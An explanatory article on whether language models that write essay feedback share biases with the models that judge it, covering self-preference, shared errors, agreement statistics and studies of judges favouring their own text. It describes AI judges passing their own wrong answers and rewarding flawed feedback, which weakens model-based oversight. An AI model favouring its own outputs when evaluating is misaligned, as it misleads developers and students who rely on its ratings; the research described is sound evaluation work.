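# Do language models that write essay feedback share biases with the models that judge it?

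## What it means for one model to judge another's feedback

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Schools and software companies now use them to comment on student essays. A student submits a draft and, within seconds, gets back a paragraph on what works and what to revise. Researchers often use a language model to judge the quality of those comments too, a method they call "LLM-as-a-judge".

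The generator is the model that writes the comments, and the judge is the model that rates them. They may be the same model, two models from one company, or unrelated models. In each case, the rating is useful only if the judge can catch what the generator gets wrong. If both make the same mistakes, or apply the same poor idea of what helps a student, the judge can give the feedback a high score without detecting its flaws.

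### One essay from start to finish

In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, Steiss, Tate and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine feedback on each of 200 history essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The students had read four sources and argued why a protest, such as the Montgomery Bus Boycott, succeeded. One student wrote that the boycott worked because Rosa Parks handed out flyers asking Black passengers to stay off the buses, but it was Jo Ann Robinson who handed them out.

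The generator was GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time and is now several generations old. The researchers gave it the essay question and the sources, and prompted it to act as a secondary school teacher and give two or three specific, actionable pieces of feedback in a friendly tone. ChatGPT began with praise, then advised the student to explain what was on Parks's flyers and how they had helped. This advice accepted the student's mistaken claim that Parks had distributed the flyers, even though the prompt contained the correct account. The human evaluator asked whether Parks had really distributed them, sent the student back to the source, and offered a sentence starter for citing it.

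Human coders scored both comments in that study, without a model judge. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete judge prompt for feedback on programming answers, which shows the kind of input a model judge would have received. The prompt contains an explanation of the task, the full scoring rubric, the question, some correct answers, the student's answer and the feedback, and it ends with a request for five whole numbers. For the boycott essay, a developer would substitute the assignment, the sources, the essay and ChatGPT's comment. Suppose the judge returns 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, where the third number is the accuracy score and a 5 means the judge found no error. Under the scale that Steiss and colleagues used, clearly inaccurate feedback should score at most 3 for accuracy. A judge that caught the mistake and gave a 3 would lower the average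 only from 3.8 to 3.4.

Whether a judge can catch an error in feedback depends partly on what the developer puts in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the sources, the judge has only its training to go on. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what judges saw on seven public benchmarks (general text, not student feedback) and found that this mattered more than which of three judges they used. Other errors can be caught from the essay alone. In another essay from the Steiss study, ChatGPT advised the student to mention specific actions by the boycott's organisers when the essay already named a few, as The Hechinger Report pointed out.

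Developers use the resulting scores in several ways. They average them to rank feedback systems. They generate several comments on an essay and keep the best-scoring one as training data, as *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) does. They can require a minimum average before releasing a product. Some use the score as a reward during training, so that the generator gradually produces more of whatever the judge rates highly. This last use is probably the most worrying, because training then reinforces any errors the judge lets through.

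### What counts as good feedback

Most rubrics for feedback go back to *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), a review of research on feedback and learning. Across 12 earlier meta-analyses, it found an average effect on achievement of 0.79 standard deviations, about twice the typical effect of schooling. But in the most systematic of those meta-analyses, the average was 0.38, and about a third of the effects were negative. Because poor feedback can leave students worse off than none, its quality needs checking.

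Hattie and Timperley argue that effective feedback answers three questions: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (progress towards it) and "Where to next?" (what to do now). On the flyers essay, the human evaluator told the student how the work stood by asking about Parks, and the sentence starter gave a next step. "Great start!" barely answers any of the three questions. Praise had one of the smallest effects in Hattie and Timperley's review, which they attribute to how little information it contains about the task.

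Steiss and colleagues turned ideas of this kind into five dimensions, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dimension | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based | Consistent reference to claims, evidence and reasoning | Only generic remarks |
| Clear directions | Specific passages, with examples the student can use | No reference to the student's text and no concrete steps |
| Accurate | No errors | Feedback that is wrong or irrelevant to the essay |
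| Essential features | The most appropriate next priority for this writer | Advice that is too hard or misses every essential feature |
| Supportive tone | Affirming language that suggests changes | No positive comment and no respectful suggestion |

Of these dimensions, a judge can assess tone from the comment alone, but it needs the essay and often the sources to assess accuracy. Assessing essential features requires a view of what this particular writer should learn next, which no document in the prompt establishes.

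A developer also has to choose the form of the score. Chen and colleagues first tried four levels per criterion, found that raters could not separate them reliably, and settled on three. Jordán, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, asked which of two comments was better on each of five criteria, such as being specific and actionable. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, split quality into 166 yes-or-no items under the headings of coverage, evidence, faithfulness and safety. Their score is the share of items that the judge marks as satisfied:

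score = (number of items satisfied) / 166

Every item has the same weight, so failing one item lowers a comment's score by 0.6 points out of 100, whether the failure is trivial or would mislead the student.

Judging feedback is different from rating the essay. An essay score can be tested against the scores human graders gave, and Jin and colleagues had thousands of these to test their system against. Feedback has no such number. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), who present a collection of college essays with instructors' comments in *SEFORA*, note that good writing feedback has no single operational definition and that a score does not tell a student how to revise. Jin and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for accurate scores can make its feedback worse. Evidence that a model grades essays like a teacher is therefore weak evidence that it can judge feedback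 like a teacher.

### Why developers use model judges

The main reasons for using a model as the judge are cost, speed and a shortage of experts. The human evaluators in the Steiss study spent 20 to 25 minutes per essay, training included, writing the feedback, and anyone rating that feedback has to read the essay too.

Training makes the problem much larger. Jin and colleagues' system produces 256 responses for each update of the model. Checking all of them against 166 items takes 42,496 judgements per update, more than any group of teachers could supply. Even the model judge was too slow and expensive to run every time, so the researchers switched it off between periodic checks whenever the average feedback score was high enough. At the end, they had people compare feedback from different versions of the system, and they report that the judge's rankings closely matched expert preferences.

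MAGIC, a system by Jordán and colleagues, shows how much that human check can change a result. It uses several copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B, each assigned to one aspect of writing, to score and comment on practice essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared MAGIC's comments with human-written commentaries on 48 essays and preferred MAGIC's 69% of the time. When three of the researchers made the same comparisons, with the third settling split votes, MAGIC's comments won only 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

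A model judge can still be useful alongside human raters. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had teachers rate 30 lesson activities and a model rate 120, and treated the model's ratings as a complement to the teachers'.

### Three ways to share a bias

"The judge shares the generator's bias" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

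Self-preference means that a judge rates text from its own model higher than the quality warrants. Suppose a teacher and a model each comment on the boycott essay, and experts give both comments a 4. The same model, acting as judge, shows self-preference if it gives its own comment a 5 and the teacher's a 4. Family preference is the same bias towards text from other models with the same developer or lineage. Chen and colleagues found a pattern consistent with self-preference in programming feedback, where OpenAI's o1 rated its own comments higher than three researchers did and teaching assistants' comments lower. But o1 had written its comments to much the same guidelines it later used to score them, so it may have been rewarding its own interpretation of those guidelines more than its own text.

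A shared error is a mistake that the generator makes and the judge misses because it would make the same one. The Parks flyers would be an example if the judge, like ChatGPT, accepted the student's version and scored the comment as accurate. A shared error doesn't require favouritism, because the judge could score a teacher's comment just as highly if it contained the same mistake.

A standard for good feedback that the generator and judge share, but experts don't, is harder to spot because every statement in the feedback may be true. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues tested 74 combinations of models and settings on college essays and measured how closely the comments matched the instructors'. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an instructor's point or adds one the instructor did not make. No combination scored above 0.4, and the match got worse as models produced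 more comments. A judge that equates thoroughness with quality would reward those longer lists. Some of the extra comments may well have been sound, since an instructor could reasonably have chosen different points. But a student who gets 15 correct suggestions and can't tell which matters most still has a problem that checking the facts won't reveal.

Models can also influence the standard through the rubric. Jin and colleagues had five models, each from a different developer, propose revisions to their 166 checklist items before people made the final changes. This may have improved the checklist, but it also means that models helped write the criteria that a model then applied.

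### Measuring agreement with kappa

To test a judge, researchers usually compare its ratings with those of people. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this can badly mislead when nearly all the feedback is good. Take an invented set of 100 comments, rated by an expert and a judge:

| | Judge: good | Judge: faulty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert: good | 89 | 5 | 94 |
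| Expert: faulty | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments. Yet two raters who each handed out 94 "goods" at random would agree on about 89, since 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low figure matters because, as the table shows, the judge passed five of the six comments the expert found faulty, a false approval rate of 83%. If the expert and the judge had each called half the comments good, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

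In the programming study, pairs of human raters gave identical scores for conversational tone 92 to 94% of the time, but kappa was only 0.24 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to most comments getting full marks, which meant that a few disagreements lowered it sharply. When kappa is low for this reason, the sample has too few bad comments to show whether raters can recognise one, and the raters need not have been careless.

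For scales with several levels, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 1 to 5, a one-point gap gets a sixteenth of the maximum penalty and a four-point gap gets all of it. If a judge gives the flyers comment a 5 for accuracy and an expert gives it a 3, the penalty is a quarter of the maximum. Researchers commonly call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

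Kappa does not show the direction of disagreements. In the MAGIC study it was 0.43 between two human raters and 0.38 between the judge and the settled human verdicts, which makes the judge look almost as good as a second person. But when the judge disagreed with the human verdicts, it tended to favour the machine's feedback, which produced the gap between 69% and 52%.

Kappa also doesn't correct for errors that two raters share. It subtracts only the agreement expected by chance. If two models both accept the claim about Rosa Parks because they learned from similar text, their agreement isn't due to chance, so kappa counts it in full. Two models can therefore have a high kappa and both be wrong. A high kappa between a judge and experienced teachers is much better evidence that the judge is right, though not perfect, since even the trained coders in the Steiss study gave identical accuracy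 scores only 68% of the time.

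## Why a generator and its judge might share errors

A developer who runs a model judge over a batch of feedback often reports a single number, the share of comments that the judge passed as good. Some of those comments are sound and deserved to pass. The rest are faulty, and the judge passed them anyway:

reported quality = (share sound × pass rate for sound feedback) + (share faulty × false approval rate)

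Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula to show that the reported figure can be too high or too low. For example, a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates quality when fewer than 75% of the answers are right and understates it when more are. At 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel, so a judge can report the correct average while getting many individual answers wrong.

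Errors that the judge shares with the generator raise the false approval rate in the second half of the formula, which increases reported quality.

### A thousand comments

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 comments on student essays, and experts find 800 sound and 200 wrong. Of the wrong comments, 120 come from a misconception about writing. For instance, the generator might treat any sentence that begins with "because" as an error and tell students to fix sentences that were fine. The other 80 are slips, such as pointing to the wrong paragraph. Two judges rate the comments. One catches 80% of each kind of error, and the other catches 80% of the slips but shares the generator's misconception.

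| | Judge without the misconception | Judge with the misconception |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound comments passed (of 800) | 800 | 800 |
| Misconceptions passed (of 120) | 24 | 120 |
| Slips passed (of 80) | 16 | 16 |
| Reported quality | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 68% |

The true figure is 80%. The two judges are equally good at catching slips, so a developer who tested them only on slips would see no difference.

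Adding a second judge with the same misconception would not help much. If it also catches 80% of the slips, but not always the same ones, the two judges agree on all but about 26 comments, or 97% of the batch. Their kappa with each other is 0.79, while each has a kappa of only 0.43 with the experts. Counting a comment as good only when both judges pass it lowers the reported share of good comments from 93.6% to 92.3%. Adding more such judges could not bring it below 92%, because they would all pass the 120 misconceptions.

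*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of how to grade short answers, makes the same point about averaging the verdicts of several judges. There is also some evidence that model judges share biases that people don't have. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which used general text, model judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not.

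If experts have labelled some of the feedback, a developer can run the formula backwards:

true quality = (reported quality − false approval rate) / (pass rate for sound feedback − false approval rate)

For the judge with the misconception, this gives (0.936 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 80%, which is correct. If the developer had instead measured the false approval rate on another generator's feedback, where all the errors were slips, the rate would have been 20%, and the correction would have given 92%, which is too high.

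Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which model's answers it is judging. On biology questions from a public benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 passed right answers from an older Gemma model only 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the difference was 53 points. The older Gemma's answers were probably harder to check, rather than favored by a model from the same family, because the unrelated Mistral Large showed a similar pattern (9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen).

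The correction fails completely when a judge finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, notes that only independent human data can then put a limit on the true number of faults.

### Where shared errors could come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is training data. Developers train language models on large, heavily overlapping collections of text, so if enough websites repeat the rule about "because", models from competing companies may both learn it. A judge's own knowledge also limits which errors it can catch. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found a strong link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade other answers to it. A judge could agree well with people overall and still struggle on the questions it couldn't answer. If the same holds for essay feedback,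 a judge is least reliable where it would have given bad advice itself. Using another company's model as the judge may not solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable.

Later training could have a similar effect. Developers adjust their models using ratings of which answers people or other models prefer. If raters tend to like warm and thorough answers, this training pushes the generator to write them and may push the judge to reward them. This mechanism seems plausible to me only in outline, and there is little direct evidence for it.

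*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. The trained versions solved more problems but were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

A judge may also favour a familiar style. For example, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) links family preference to low perplexity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a comment that reads smoothly might also score higher for accuracy.

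Sometimes one model has learned directly from the other. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 general prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students. The researchers compared the judges in pairs, measuring how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the pair's average for that student. With Mistral 7B as the student, the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6%. It was still about 20% when the training answers came through an intermediate model, and fell to 8.9% when the judge was only closely related to the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o and Llama showed essentially no effect, so training a student on a judge's answers doesn't always bias the judge.

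The judges were poor at recognising text from their own student models, yet the bias for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style. A company would run the same risk if it trained a small feedback model on GPT's comments and then used GPT as the judge, or if it trained its judge on the generator's comments.

Two unrelated models can also share a standard because a developer gave them the same rubric. If the rubric asks for a remark on every aspect of the essay, the generator will write long lists and the judge will reward them. Replacing the judge with another company's model would not fix this, because the new judge would use the same rubric.

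### Is model-on-model judging circular?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the much stronger claim that when one language model evaluates another, the justification is "circular by construction", and that a better judge can't fix this. Their paper is a conceptual argument about AI agents and contains no experiments.

They start from what it takes to justify a statement, which in their account is a chain of valid reasoning that leads back to observations. A further step strengthens the justification only if it adds new observations or new rules of reasoning that someone has independently validated. They then make three assumptions about a typical system:

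1. The system treats the outputs of its main model and of its tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is another language model.
3. Text from a language model can influence which statements the system accepts.

Under these assumptions, one model generates a claim, a second approves it, and the system records the approval as evidence. But the approval is only another claim generated by a language model. In the boycott example, a judge would give ChatGPT's advice about Parks's flyers a 5 for accuracy, and the product would list the comment as verified, although it had never been checked against the historical source.

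The argument is right that approval by a second model is not an observation. But the theorem depends on its assumptions, as Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge. A developer who treats the judge's score as a fallible measurement, with error rates estimated from expert labels, is no longer making the second assumption.

A judge can also be the same kind of system as the generator without making the same mistakes. In the 1,000-comment example, the judge without the misconception has no documents that the generator lacked, so on Romanchuk and Bondar's definition its approval adds nothing. Yet its approval raises the chance that a randomly drawn comment is sound from 80% to 95%. Approval by the judge with the misconception raises it only to 85%, entirely because that judge catches slips. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that these percentages are known only because experts labelled the comments.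 That is a good reason to check judges against experts, but it doesn't make the judges useless.

A second reply is that checking can be easier than writing, as with a Sudoku, which is hard to complete but easy to verify. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, none of them about feedback, and measured how much keeping only the answers a judge passed would raise accuracy. In the 1,000-comment example, the two judges would raise it by 15 and 5 points. The gains were largest on logic puzzles and mathematics, and smaller on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

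Models gained least from checking their own answers. For newer reasoning models, the gain was close to zero, perhaps because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses, compared with 1 to 2% for two older model families. A current model that rates its own feedback may similarly repeat a check it has already done.

A judge of essay feedback can easily check whether the essay already contains what a comment asks for, but deciding what the writer should work on next takes the same judgement as writing the comment did.

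The judge may also have information that the generator lacked, which even Romanchuk and Bondar count as new observations. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a system answered that its sources did not contain the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the sources, it pointed to the passage that gave the cost. On one benchmark, three judges' accuracy, averaged across faulty and sound text, was 57 to 59% without the source and 78 to 80% with it (guessing would give 50%).

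Giving the judge a reference answer is riskier. On questions with correct answers, Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model with good human-written references agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. But for news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from having the article. Essay feedback can also take many acceptable forms, so a judge given one teacher's comment may mark down a different comment that is just as good.

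The circularity argument is therefore strongest when the judge sees only what the generator saw, would have given the same bad advice, and has its approval treated as proof. The reply is stronger when checking a document can reveal the error, or when experts have shown that the judge catches mistakes the generator makes. Even then, model judgements can replace only some of the human work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

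### What each kind of shared bias predicts

If a judge has a self-preference, it should overrate its own model's feedback by more than it overrates other feedback. Measuring this takes four average scores. Here are some invented ones on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Judge | Experts | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-written feedback | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Human-written feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The difference-in-differences is the first gap minus the second:

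self-preference = (judge − experts, on model-written feedback) − (judge − experts, on human-written feedback)

The judge favours the model's feedback over the human feedback by 0.4 points more than the experts do. Simpler comparisons would overstate this bias. The judge rates the model's feedback 0.5 points above the human feedback, but the experts also rate it 0.1 points higher. The judge rates the model's feedback 0.6 points above the experts' score, but it also rates the human feedback 0.2 points above their score.

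These corrections can change the result a great deal. Awuni and colleagues compared four families of models on general text. They first measured how much more each judge supported its own family than the others, but this mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. By that measure, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi appeared unbiased. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and for two judges with inflated ratings.

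The difference-in-differences assumes that a one-point difference is the same on the judge's scale as on the experts'. It may not be, especially near the top, where a lenient judge has no room to go higher. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption with a regression that estimates how closely each judge follows the human scores, and then how much it adds for its own text and for text from models in its family. Using rankings also avoids the problem, but can give a different result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, one GPT judge scored its own answers lower than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

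A positive result also doesn't prove favouritism. Suppose teachers write another 1,000 comments, of which 200 contain slips and none contains the misconception about "because". The judge with the misconception would rate 84.0% of these comments as good, 4 points too high. It overstated the generator's quality by 13.6 points, so the difference-in-differences is 9.6 points, even though the judge's ratings don't depend on who wrote each comment. A shared standard can have the same effect, for example if the judge gives higher ratings to long lists and the model writes more of them than teachers do.

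Other tests can help to separate the three explanations:

| Test | Self-preference | Shared error | Shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher's comment contains the same flaw | The judge scores it lower than the model's | The judge passes it just as often | The judge scores it just as highly |
| An unrelated model judges the same comment | The extra credit disappears | The error still passes if that model makes it too | The score stays high if that model has the same standard |
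| The judge sees the source text | Little change | It catches errors that the source contradicts | Little change |

The first test is the most useful, because it keeps the flaw the same and changes only the author. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a similar idea to general questions, comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If the two rates are the same, the question was probably just hard for the judge. For essay feedback, a developer could add comments from another company's model to the teachers' comments. If the judge overrates both models' comments equally, it prefers machine-written feedback in general. A comparison with teachers alone would make this look like self-preference.

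## Experiments on whether models favour their own text

Researchers have looked for self-preference in ratings of news summaries, chatbot answers, mathematics, code and medical advice. None of the experiments in this section used comments on student essays, where the effect could be larger or smaller. The experiments are most useful for working out why a judge might favour its own text, because the reason determines whether using a different judge would help.

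### Recognising its own writing

An early explanation was that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to another one and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. They asked each question twice, with the summaries in swapped order, because the order often changed the models' answers (25% of the time for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

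GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. To check whether this preference was justified, the researchers hired 20 people to compare the models' summaries. They chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller lead than GPT-4 gave itself. They did not rate the human-written summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the models' summaries were better than those.

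The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. The researchers also swapped the labels that named each summary's source. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but on the other the labels made no clear difference. Recognition and self-preference are correlated in these models, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove that one causes the other.

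Developers usually show a judge one comment at a time, which makes it harder for the judge to recognise its own text. When GPT-4 saw a single summary, it almost never identified the summary as its own, even when it had written it. Its ratings still showed signs of self-preference.

### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper first circulated in 2024, proposed a different explanation. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and had eight models judge the same pairs. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement:

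bias = (agreement when people prefer the judge's own answer) − (agreement when people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Three weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers.

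This measure can make an accurate judge look biased if the judge's own answers are usually better and people sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the better answer 92% of the time. They would prefer the other answer in 122 pairs and be wrong in 76 of them. A judge that always picked the better answer would choose GPT-4's in those 76 pairs, and its bias would come out at 0.62, higher than the 0.520 measured for GPT-4. GPT-4 may well have favoured itself, but 0.520 is probably an overestimate.

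To explain the bias, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it, and then:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. On average, every model that Wataoka and colleagues could test had lower perplexity on its own answers than on other models' answers. Four of the six models also scored low-perplexity answers higher than people did, to about the same extent whether or not the model had written the answer. On this account, a judge favours any text that is familiar to it, and its own text is the most familiar. Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias,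 so the account is untested on that model.

If familiarity is the cause, switching to another company's model as the judge would only partly fix the problem, because many of the same phrases will be familiar to two models trained on much of the same material. Both could give a high score to a comment that opens with praise and works through a neat list of suggestions, and a low score to a teacher's blunt note about Rosa Parks.

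Awuni and colleagues tested the idea on judges that never rated their own text. They used four families of older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. The family preference averaged 6.7 percentage points and remained after the researchers controlled for human ratings. When they also controlled for how predictable each answer was, the estimated preference fell by 61%. Familiarity may explain less of the preference than this drop suggests, because predictable answers may also be better.

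### Deserved and undeserved preference

A judge that prefers its own text may simply be right. In Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, the researchers used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a computer could check each answer. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures:

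deserved share = (own answer chosen and correct) / (own answer chosen)

harmful rate = (own answer chosen but wrong) / (own answer wrong)

Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges. They preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When the largest Qwen model chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (its "harmful rate").

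Both figures can be high because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in 940 of them. Its answer is wrong in the other 40, and it still chooses it in 34. Its deserved share is 940/974, or 97%, and its harmful rate is 34/40, or 85%. A developer who looked only at the deserved share would think the judge was very reliable, even though it misses most of its own faulty answers, which a judge is meant to find.

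The harmful rate fell when the judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and it fell further with models trained to reason at length. The improvement was larger in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, perhaps because longer reasoning doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned the fact.

### Uncertainty that looks like favouritism

The harmful rate has its own problem, which is that it can be high even when a judge doesn't favour its own text. A judge that can't identify the correct answer and picks between the two at random will choose its own wrong answer half the time, giving a harmful rate of 50%. This is likely to happen often, because the harmful rate counts only questions that the judge itself answered wrongly, and those tend to be hard.

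*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, first released in January 2026, corrects for this by subtracting how often the judge chooses another model's inferior answer over the same better one:

self-preference = (chance of choosing its own inferior answer) − (chance of choosing another model's inferior answer)

The researchers repeated the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues and of Chen, Wei and colleagues, along with two others, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results show how much difference the correction makes:

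| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer | Chose another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, one set of news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

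The researchers attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. After correction, 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a preference for other models, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The average reduction of 89.6% is slightly misleading, because individual reductions can exceed 100%. Llama 3.2 3B's apparent self-preference on factual questions fell from 18.7 to −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%. Results like this raise the average and can hide cases where a lot of bias remained.

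The correction weakens the oldest result most. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior news summaries more often than its own, the opposite of what Panickssery and colleagues reported. However, this reversal is based on only 104 summaries in the set shown above, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior. I would not conclude that GPT-4 was biased against itself, but the original evidence that it favoured itself now looks weak.

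The bias that remains after the correction is mostly in larger models. On factual questions, seven of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, and the gap for the Qwen models grew with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The correction also moved Llama 3.1 8B from among the more biased judges of general instructions to among the less biased. A developer who relied on the uncorrected figures could easily have chosen the wrong judge.

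The correction also removes any bias that a judge has towards machine-written text in general. If the judge rates all models' answers equally highly, the two terms cancel and the result is zero. That is correct when measuring whether a judge favours itself, but the general bias would still distort a developer's comparison of a model's comments with a teacher's. A wrong verdict also lets a faulty answer pass, whatever the reason for the verdict. In the table, the largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of beating the right one. Much of this was due to uncertainty, but that would make no difference to a school.

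Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the corrected bias either. It reduced the bias of some judges, but self-preference rose among the Qwen models and on factual questions overall. This may be consistent with the earlier result, because reasoning can help a judge spot more mistakes by every author, including itself, which lowers the harmful rate without making the judge more even-handed.

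### Newer models

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on yes-or-no criteria. This is closer to how developers often check feedback. Some criteria were completely objective, such as whether a response contained no commas or whether a program passed a particular test. The researchers compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models:

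ratio = (share of own failures passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures passed)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but the denominator was very small because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. Among programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15. On simple instructions like the one about commas, most of the 12 ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

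GPT-5's high ratio could come partly from the model repeating its own mistakes rather than from favouritism, since it may misread a problem the same way when it writes a program and when it checks that program.

On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after allowing for how lenient it was in general. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. If this carries over to essay feedback, a judge's scores for tone may need more checking than its scores for factual accuracy.

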